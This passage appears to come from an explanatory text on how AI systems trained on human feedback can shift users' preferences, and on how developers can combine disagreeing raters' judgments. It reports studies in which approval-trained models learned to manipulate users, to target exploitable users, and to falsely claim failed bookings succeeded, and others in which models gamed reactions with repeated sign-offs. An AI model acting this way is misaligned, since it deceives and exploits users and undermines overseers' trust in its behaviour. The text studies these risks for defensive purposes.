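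### Separating the assistant's effect from other changes

Random wavering changes individual answers but leaves the overall share roughly constant. If 70% of a large group prefer the praise in January and the group is only wavering, about 70% will prefer it in April, though not all of them will be the same people.

A developer can separate ordinary growth from the assistant's effect by randomly giving half the group the assistant and the other half nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the owners preferred praise at first. By April, the share is 60% among owners without the assistant, because running a café has taught them to value warnings, and 75% among owners with it. Ordinary growth lowered the share by 10 points, and the assistant left it 15 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Asking again after a month without the assistant would show whether the difference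 lasts.

This comparison follows the definition in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). A system influences people's preferences, even accidentally, if those preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. To find out whether the training reward encourages the change, the developer needs a third group whose assistant had the same training except for users' ratings. If a taste for praise grows only among people whose assistant learned from ratings, the ratings are the likely cause.

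Doing nothing is a useful baseline for measuring influence, but it isn't always a good outcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that this baseline can limit manipulation but is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve harm, such as addiction or discrimination. Measured against it, an assistant that helps a gambler stop wanting to gamble is also influencing them.

### Rewards that depend on the person's state

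An ordinary reward function gives an action the same score whenever it occurs in the same situation. Carroll and colleagues instead write the reward as

R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1))

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the system's action, and s_(t+1) is the state that follows. The new element is θ, the person's "cognitive state," which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge the action. Each action can change both the world and θ, so the person can score the same event differently at different times.

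The developer therefore has to choose which θ to use when scoring each step: the person's initial state, their state at that step, or their final state. Each choice gives a different training objective.

### A two-month example

Suppose an assistant can treat a new café owner in one of three ways. It can give plain answers, which don't change the owner's preferences. It can teach bookkeeping, which the owner finds tedious at first but later values. Or it can ration its praise until the owner craves praise. Any change in preferences happens at the end of the first month. The table gives invented scores for the two months.

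| What the assistant does | Initial preferences | Current preferences each month | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Teaches bookkeeping | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Rations praise | −3 − 3 = −6 | −3 + 5 = 2 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Scoring the assistant by the owner's final preferences rewards it for making the owner crave praise, because it then scores 10 instead of 4. The owner's original objection, worth −6, doesn't count.

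Judging by initial preferences prevents this, but it also blocks the bookkeeping lessons. An owner who had taken the lessons would be glad of them, and might score them at 6 and two months of plain answers at only 2.

Judging by current preferences favors plain answers over two months but rationed praise over three, when the totals are 6 for plain answers, 5 for bookkeeping and 7 for rationed praise. Over the longer period, two very good months outweigh one bad one. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with two cognitive states and a permanent change. In those cases, a system that looks far enough ahead will change the person if the changed person gives higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could.

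These totals also assume that scores from different versions of the owner are comparable. A 5 from a version who craves praise may not represent more benefit than a 3 from a version who can read their own accounts. Comparison labels can't be used to check this, because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between a single version's scores.

### Other objectives and their flaws

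Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives in all and find that each either permits undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system can do very little. The table shows how the other five apply to the café example if plain answers count as doing nothing.

| Objective | Choice in the café example | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the preferences the owner would have had without the assistant | Plain answers | Can't improve on how the owner would have developed anyway |
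| Judge by current preferences, but forbid any influence on them | Plain answers | Rules out teaching |
| Consider only the present month | Plain answers | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Judge by one self that the developer considers correct | Depends on the self | The developer has to defend the choice |
| Act only if every possible self prefers it to doing nothing | Plain answers | Often permits nothing useful |

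Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player who cares only about serving plates would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximizes the player's initial preferences has a reason to keep the player away from the onions. In another of their examples, a man named Derek wants to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

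No formula that only combines the scores can avoid these problems. In one case, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a change he would hate beforehand and like afterwards. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she resents when tired and welcomes once she has some energy. Carroll and colleagues give the two cases the same mathematical structure, yet most people would probably approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards, the developer has to add a normative assumption, in this case about which changes are legitimate.

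### How the problem affects each target

A *quick judgment* comes after the reply has had some effect on the rater, which is why Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to judging by final preferences. Months of warm replies can also change what sounds cold, so a neutral greeting that seemed fine in January may seem rude in April.

An assistant can influence a rater's *considered judgment* through the information the rater considers. If the assistant tells the café owner only about cafés that succeeded, an hour's thought may make the owner more confident in the plan. Hindsight simulation can correct the owner's forecast, but it can't correct a change in how the owner values the result.

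*Second-order preferences* can shift too. An assistant might suggest, week after week, that wanting criticism is a way of punishing yourself. The owner could end up enjoying praise and no longer wishing they didn't. The assistant would then satisfy both preferences, but only after removing the one that conflicted with giving praise. The owner would resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, in that we can't tell how he came to be content from the fact that he is.

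A person's later endorsement therefore can't prove that a change was legitimate if the system also produced the endorsement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering," in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. The paper describes this risk but doesn't measure it. Endorsement is still some evidence, since the owner who learned bookkeeping also endorses the change. It is better evidence if the person still endorses the change after spending time away from the assistant, learning how the change came about, and hearing a good argument against it.

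### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to test whether training on approval teaches manipulation. The models learned to encourage harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement in therapy-style chats, a model learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed these behaviors.

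The researchers designed some users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what behavior training can produce but not how often real users would reward it. The experiment also mainly concerns exploiting users' existing weaknesses, and only one setting came close to changing what users wanted. In that setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, the model nudged undecided users into a harmful act, they enjoyed it, and their ratings rose.

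Meta later tried training on the approval of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained versions of a Llama 3 model partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply. Users added one to about 0.1% of replies. In every version, the researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but they varied the weight on predicted hearts between 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

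Helpfulness and safety scores both fell as the weight on hearts increased. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Training too hard for hearts produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation, so a model can get more hearts by saying goodbye.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week, which they took as a sign of longer-term satisfaction. This is a weak check on whether the system changed users' preferences, because someone who had come to crave praise would also keep coming back. The study measured users' reactions but did not measure such changes.

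*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Some users who had sent messages written by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." These users could still see that something had gone wrong, but someone whose values had shifted to match the message would have no regret to report. The paper looked at single conversations, so it couldn't detect such a shift.

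These studies show that systems trained on approval learn to exploit it when they can. None followed real users long enough to show that such training changes what people want. Whether it could depends partly on how easily a conversation can change someone's mind.

### How far AI systems can move people's views

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

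| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them. Even so, none of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

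In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It averaged 294 words per message, against 54 for the elite debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. This is a problem for relying on considered judgments, because giving raters more to consider may change their views without making them better informed.

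Most of the effect had worn off when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation.

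The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, so the results show that AI systems can persuade people, but not whether they learn to do so when rewarded for approval. The participants also changed their views on policies rather than on what makes a good reply. The effect of a single conversation fades, which is reassuring, but an assistant that someone uses every day can repeat its message before that happens.

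### Safeguards and their costs

**One option is to collect judgments from people who haven't used the system.** Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the outside annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. Outsiders know less about the user's situation and can't report the user's second-order preferences. They may be hard to find, and people who don't use chatbots may differ from users in other ways. Judges who have spent a few months away from the system might be a practical substitute. The effect of a single conversation mostly fades in that time, but nobody seems to have measured how long the effects of daily use last.

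Training a model on outsiders' judgments doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Who's in Charge?*, a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

One option is to fix the standard before the user is exposed to the system. The café owner could state in January how much criticism they want, and the developer could judge the assistant by that answer all year. This stops the assistant from scoring better by changing the owner's mind, but it also ignores anything the owner learns. Updating the standard from time to time may not help because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone whom the system has already changed may just ask for more of the same. Any review of the standard should therefore include people who have not been exposed to the system.

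The early standard also depends on how the developer words the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers reworded the question to bring raters' choices closer to one assumed model of preference, which led to better learned reward functions. A rewording designed for the regret model gave no consistent improvement. The researchers were trying to reduce errors, but a developer could use the same method to get the initial answers it wanted.

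**One option is to require endorsement from both the earlier and the later self.** In the café example, this rules out both rationed praise and bookkeeping, because the initial owner scores each below plain answers. The stricter version proposed by Carroll and colleagues requires approval from every self the system could produce. That includes the owner who craves praise, even though this owner would exist only if the assistant had rationed its praise.

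A less restrictive approach is to ask the person for permission before the change, instead of asking for a score. The owner may expect to hate bookkeeping and still agree to a month of it, but probably wouldn't agree to a month of learning to crave praise. After the change and a break, the owner can confirm the decision. The earlier answer provides most of the protection, because the assistant could have produced the later one. This approach works only for changes that someone can describe in advance, and the assistant shouldn't write the description.

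The developer can restrict the means of influence, whatever the result, by forbidding lies, hidden alternatives, threats to withdraw affection and appeals aimed at one person's insecurities, while allowing evidence and open argument. This permits the bookkeeping lessons and forbids rationed praise, without deciding whether the person's earlier or later preferences are right. It is probably the best place to start, but training can produce methods of influence that the rules don't cover. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking at all.

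Honesty rules would also allow a system to make many true but one-sided claims. Shorter, slower replies would reduce the pressure from these claims, but each reply would give users less information.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how often a model behaves manipulatively from how much it changes people's beliefs or actions, and a developer can test the two separately. One of the paper's measures places beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 and counts a belief as flipped when someone crosses 50 to the side the model was promoting. This measure counts a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 5 to 45, so developers should also report the size of the change.

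These safeguards take time and money, and *Constructive Alignment* argues that the requirements should increase with a system's influence. A tool that formats invoices hardly needs an unexposed comparison group, but if an assistant advises the same person every day, its developer should test it against such a group before training it on that person's approval.

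## Handling disagreement between raters

Two café owners can disagree about the praise even if each gives the same answer every time and neither has used the assistant before. If a developer trains one model on both owners' labels, the usual method settles the disagreement through an implicit voting rule, which doesn't always favor the reply that most raters prefer.

### Five causes of disagreement

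Raters disagree for at least five reasons, and more thought should remove only some of them.

| Cause | Example with the café plan | Should reflection reduce it? | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | One rater overlooks that the budget has no rent | Yes, if the rater checks | Fact-checking, or several raters |
| Different readings of the question | One takes "better" to mean kinder, another takes it to mean more useful | Not by itself | A clearer question |
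| Missing information | Only one rater knows what shops on the street cost | Yes, once both know | The same facts for everyone |
| Different tastes | One likes short replies, another likes detail | No | Individual settings |
| Different values | One thinks adults should take their own risks, another thinks an assistant must warn them | Sometimes | A fair way to decide |

Raters who interpret the question differently may disagree more firmly after an hour of thought, because each is answering a different question. Reflection also gives raters with different tastes no reason to agree. If raters who like short replies switch to long ones after reflection, they may have adopted whichever preference was easiest to justify, as seems to have happened with the posters.

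Reflection can reduce or increase disagreement about values. Two raters who disagree about a reply may discover that they share a principle, such as warning people about losses they can't undo. Two who chose the same reply may discover that their reasons are incompatible and that they will disagree about the next one. A developer therefore can't judge a method of reflection by how much it reduces disagreement overall. It should reduce disagreement that comes from errors and missing information, and the developer can check this on questions with known answers.

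### Published agreement rates

The following figures predate 2025 and describe the datasets of that time. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that human annotators' scores agreed with those of domain experts about 70% of the time, while a group of AI annotators agreed with the experts about 64% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed at a similar rate, 63%, but these rates are hard to compare because the tasks and reference judges differed.

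*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often annotators disagreed, using the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously released only combined ones. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the replies in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues called a pair *diverging* if annotators preferred different replies and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

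The reported weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they agree perfectly.

These rates alone don't show that people want different things. Suppose four raters share the same preference on every pair, but each clicks the wrong reply 11.3% of the time, which would make each rater's answers on a retest match their earlier ones 80% of the time. At least one rater would then differ from the others on 38% of pairs. That is close to MultiPref's 39%, though the comparison is loose because real raters could record ties and Zhang and colleagues left out the mildest disagreements. A developer can measure real differences by asking the same raters to repeat some comparisons. If raters match their own earlier answers more often than they match one another, their preferences probably differ.

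The strongest disagreements are harder to explain as careless mistakes. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other.

### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

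| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
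| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, garbled or otherwise faulty replies | 14% | 24% |

Response length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. In an example of an unclear request, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One reply described the server's good qualities, while the other played the part by showing a prompt and waiting for a command.

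Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts and labels, and nobody gave the annotators time to reconsider. What looks like a preference about length can also be a mistake. One annotator may like detail, while another picks the long reply because it looks thorough and doesn't notice that it is wrong. When three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

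The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from a dataset designed to provoke harmful replies, which may explain why refusals caused so many more disagreements there. A developer who wants to know how much reflection could reduce disagreement needs to sort the disagreements in a sample of its own data by cause.

### How a reward model ranks divided opinion

Developers often replace several raters' labels with the majority's choice before training, so a three-to-two split and a unanimous verdict become the same label. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores and measured the average gap between the scores it predicted for two replies. The gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better reply, 0.86 when most called the pair a tie, and 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite replies. The model therefore predicted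 almost as strong a preference on the most divisive pairs as on those where annotators agreed.

Keeping every label avoids that loss, but the reward model still has to produce one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by their average win rate against the others, if raters compare every pair equally often and the model is flexible enough. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

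Suppose raters compare three replies to the café plan. Reply A only praises it, reply B praises it and mentions the missing rent, and reply C gives blunt objections. Fifty-five raters rank them A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, praise | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B, praise and rent | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
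| C, blunt objections | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

Reply A beats each rival with 55% of the votes, but reply B has the highest average win rate and therefore the highest score. The fitted Bradley–Terry formula scores B about 0.53 above A, which predicts that 63% of raters will choose B over A, when only 45% do. At the penalty strength of λ = 0.1 from the earlier café example, training would multiply the odds of B over A by about 200.

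Reply B wins only because reply C is in the comparison, though B may still be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. If raters had compared just A and B, A would have scored higher by 0.20. No rater places A between B and C, so C acts as a weaker copy of B, and B's easy wins over it raise B's score. Even with C included, A would score highest if the developer collected more than 4.5 times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair. Developers who let a model generate the replies for comparison may therefore influence the ranking without meaning to.

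### How reflection and the voting rule interact

Suppose 15 of the 55 raters who put praise first think about the rent and adopt the others' ranking. A majority of 60 raters now prefers reply B to A. The reward model already ranked B first and still does, with average win rates of 0.80 for B, 0.40 for A and 0.30 for C. A developer who follows the majority would therefore train different assistants on quick and considered judgments, while one who uses a standard reward model would favor B either way.

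Reflection can also change the reward model's ranking without changing the majority. Suppose the 55 keep their ranking, while the 45 decide that blunt objections are worse than praise and rank the replies B, A, C. Reply A still beats B by 55 to 45, and nobody has changed their first choice. But A now wins every comparison with C, so its average win rate rises to 0.775, ahead of B's 0.725. The developer therefore has to choose a way of combining judgments before it can tell how much the choice between quick and considered judgments matters.

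Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If 36 of the 55 falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.545, just below that of A. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users might.

### When a minority has more at stake

Neither the majority nor the average win rate shows how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the assistant to leave it out, although the students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

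They show that a reward model does rank replies by average benefit when raters' differences from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, and a mild further condition holds. The grant example breaks the same-distribution requirement because opinions vary far more about the grant than about other advice. In general, even unlimited comparisons from unidentified raters aren't enough to rank replies by average benefit.

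Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare this can cost. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average benefit any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average benefit that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what was possible. The result rests on these assumptions:

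- Each user values every reply at a number u between 0 and 1, and adding these numbers across users makes sense.
- Each user chooses reply x over reply y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). This is a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person, and a higher β means more reliable choices.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons and considers one prompt at a time.

Suppose β is 5 and 20% of students value the reply about the grant at 1 and all other replies at 0. The remaining 80% value the grant reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. The low-income students choose the grant reply 99.3% of the time and the rest choose it 37.8% of the time, so its overall win rate is

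0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50

The other replies also tie with one another, so the win rates don't distinguish the grant reply, although its average value is 0.20 and every other reply's is 0.08. The formula flattens out for large differences, so a desperate need produces only slightly more votes than a clear preference.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

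(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit. It looks for a model whose replies, on average, at least half of raters would choose over those of any permitted rival. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If the trained model can move any distance from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the same expression. The table converts both guarantees into shares of the best possible average.

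| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Share guaranteed by Nash learning | Share guaranteed by RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 20% | 4% |

Reliable raters make the worst case worse because their mild and strong preferences both produce nearly unanimous choices.

RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to the starting model, with distortion that grows exponentially in β. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve a reply that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but wrongly scores the two replies that the trained model has to choose between. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this case. In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, direct preference optimization behaves exactly like RLHF. They leave open whether distortion can still grow exponentially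 when the comparisons match what the starting model writes, so developers have good reason to collect matching comparisons.

These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how far an ordinary chat assistant falls short. They also measure success by average welfare, which could be high while one group does badly. The utilities could describe any of the candidate targets. If they describe quick reactions, a method with no distortion would maximize the average quick reaction, including pleasure at flattery.

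### Distributional reward models

A reward model can predict a distribution of scores across raters for each reply, instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the model predicts the mean and variance of each reply's scores.

The spread of raters' preferences matters because raters may split 50-50 between two replies whether they are nearly indifferent or deeply divided. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these cases by how strongly raters prefer one reply. Their model treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie and one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. Suppose the score difference between two replies averages zero across raters. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of raters will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will, and 45% will significantly prefer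 one reply or the other.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how often a model rated a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing, while the new models succeeded 58 to 65% of the time. The best new models also predicted which reply annotators preferred about as well as ordinary models did.

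A developer can use the predicted spread to find questions that need more raters or a separate policy. The developer can also train the system cautiously, by rewarding replies according to a low score in the predicted range instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels from 2022. They tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a system into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of the prompts, compared with 13% for the best distributional model using low scores. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. When the distributional models used average scores, they did worse than the ordinary model, scoring the harmful reply higher on 30 to 32% of prompts.

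The tests covered only the reward models, not assistants trained on them. Caution also gives the harshest raters something close to a veto. That may be right for instructions on making weapons, but on a political question it could reward replies that avoid saying anything.

### Juries, groups and persons

In *jury learning*, the developer decides whose judgments count and in what proportion. A model first learns to predict how each rater would judge a reply. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six low-income and six high-income students, and the system combines the predicted judgments of raters who fit that description.

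This makes the choice of raters explicit, whereas a standard dataset gives most weight to whoever produced the most labels. In the Pell Grant example, a jury split evenly by income would choose the grant reply about 69% of the time, with the same utilities. But the developer can get almost any verdict by changing the jury, so it should choose the members before seeing the results and explain why those people should decide. The predictions may also be poor for groups with few raters.

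Separate models for groups or individuals remove the need for a single verdict. They suit differences of taste, since one user can have short replies and another can have long ones. When a request is unclear, the assistant can often ask the user what they meant. Separate models handle facts poorly, because the café budget omits rent no matter who reads it, and they don't resolve conflicts of value that affect other people. A personal model trained on one user's quick judgments may also learn to flatter that user more effectively. Group models need less data from each person, but they treat a low-income student who has already secured funding like one who hasn't.

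### Choosing a voting rule

A developer who can predict how each person would score the options can combine those scores with any voting rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses several. A utilitarian rule gives everyone's predicted scores equal weight, while a rule inspired by Rawls considers only the score of the person who likes an option least. Both rules require comparing how strongly different people feel, and people can gain influence by exaggerating. Rules that use only rankings avoid that form of exaggeration but ignore how much is at stake for each person.

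Some ranking rules also satisfy *independence of clones*, which means that adding near-copies of an option doesn't change which side wins. Such a rule would stop reply C from lifting reply B above reply A. Nash learning would also choose A if it weren't kept close to the starting model, because A beats both rivals. If no reply beats all the others, Nash learning mixes several. For example, if three equal groups of raters ranked the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, it would give each reply a third of the time.

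| Method | Reply favored by the 55 and 45 raters | What the developer needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | B | Ordinary labels | Other replies in the comparison change the winner |
| Nash learning or majority vote | A | Enough comparisons between the leading replies | A narrow majority overrides people with more at stake |
| Cautious distributional model | B, which nobody ranks last | Several labels per pair, preferably with strength | The harshest raters get a veto |
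| Jury | Depends on the members | Identified raters | The developer picks the verdict by picking the jury |
| Group or personal models | A for the 55, B for the 45 | Data on each group or person | Flattery, stereotypes and harm to others |

How to handle disagreement between raters should depend on its cause. Majority voting is a sensible way to reduce independent errors, and personal settings suit differences in taste. Conflicts of value require a decision about fairness, which may need raters with the authority to make it. Developers should also collect several labels from each person and record which labels came from the same person, because, as Gölz and colleagues point out, patterns in one user's choices might reveal a strongly held minority preference that single comparisons hide.

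### Whether discussion brings agreement

Before choosing a rule, a developer could ask raters to discuss the question and see how much disagreement remains. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied a form of discussion in which an AI system acts as the mediator. They called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can lead to agreement. It worked as follows:

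1. About five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A personal reward model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to select the best ones.
4. Participants rated and ranked these drafts, then wrote private criticisms of the winner.
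5. The system revised the statement, and participants voted again.

In total, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of trained but nonprofessional human mediators 56% of the time. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the larger side's share of the group minus the smaller side's, and it rose by about eight percentage points on average. In the first of the three main samples, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

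Eight points is a modest change. When one person in a group of five switches sides and turns a 3–2 split into a 4–1 split, the measure rises by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to about one switch for every five groups. In the first sample, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and hadn't changed in 60%.

The original team also used the system to run a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Groups again became less divided, and on some subjects their views moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for example, but opinions on Brexit didn't move. This replication wasn't independent, and neither is the team's 2026 follow-up, which analyzes the earlier results.

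Discussion can also go well without producing agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a political argument an AI assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their positions on policy didn't change.

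### Agreement through conformity

Participants may have moved toward the group because they wanted to fit in. The Habermas Machine results give this explanation some support, since majorities grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and minorities in only 20 to 26%. But Tessler and colleagues had three reasons to doubt it. Participants wrote and voted in private, which reduced social pressure. Agreement didn't rise in a separate sample of 372 people who rated one another's opinions without any group statement. Groups that saw more statements favoring the majority were no more likely to move toward it.

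These checks make it less likely that participants simply sided with the majority, because those who read the individual opinions could see how many people were on each side. But a polished statement presented as the group's position may exert more pressure than five separate opinions. The statement's apparent neutrality may also influence people. In a letter summarized in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand how its designers chose the ranking method and tuned the models. The surveys also came immediately after the discussions, so they don't show whether people kept their new views.

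Other critics question the goal of consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the system overemphasizes agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions alone. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe similarly argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement without adopting its view. That defends the statements, but it also means developers shouldn't treat a person's approval of a group statement as a label for what that person prefers.

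Other raters' answers are evidence on matters of fact, so following them is sometimes reasonable. If four raters say that a budget leaves out rent, the fifth has good reason to look again. But their opinions of a limerick are no evidence of whether the fifth rater enjoys it.

An experiment could separate the effect of arguments on raters from the effect of how many other people accept them. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants talk to a persuasive AI agent either alone or alongside a second agent that gives way or holds out. A developer could adapt this design by showing all raters the same arguments and varying only the number of people who appear to accept them. If raters change their judgments when only that number changes, conformity explains at least part of their agreement. Simulated discussions between language models can't replace this test. In *DEBATE*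 (2025), groups of models playing people converged more strongly than the human groups did. Further training reduced this difference, but some other differences remained.

For ordinary labeling, the developer should first collect each rater's independent answer. Raters can then exchange reasons without seeing the vote count, answer again in private, and repeat the comparison a few weeks later. The developer should keep all three answers, because labels given after a discussion are no longer independent, so a majority among them is weaker evidence than the same majority among independent answers. If the 55 raters still prefer the praise after learning about the rent and hearing the case for mentioning it, the remaining disagreement is probably about taste or values, and another discussion is unlikely to settle it.

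## Combining the kinds of feedback and checking the result

One week's labels may cover limericks, greetings and business plans, so a developer needn't choose a single target for everything an assistant does. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Name the target for each kind of task, and write down whose judgment counts and why.
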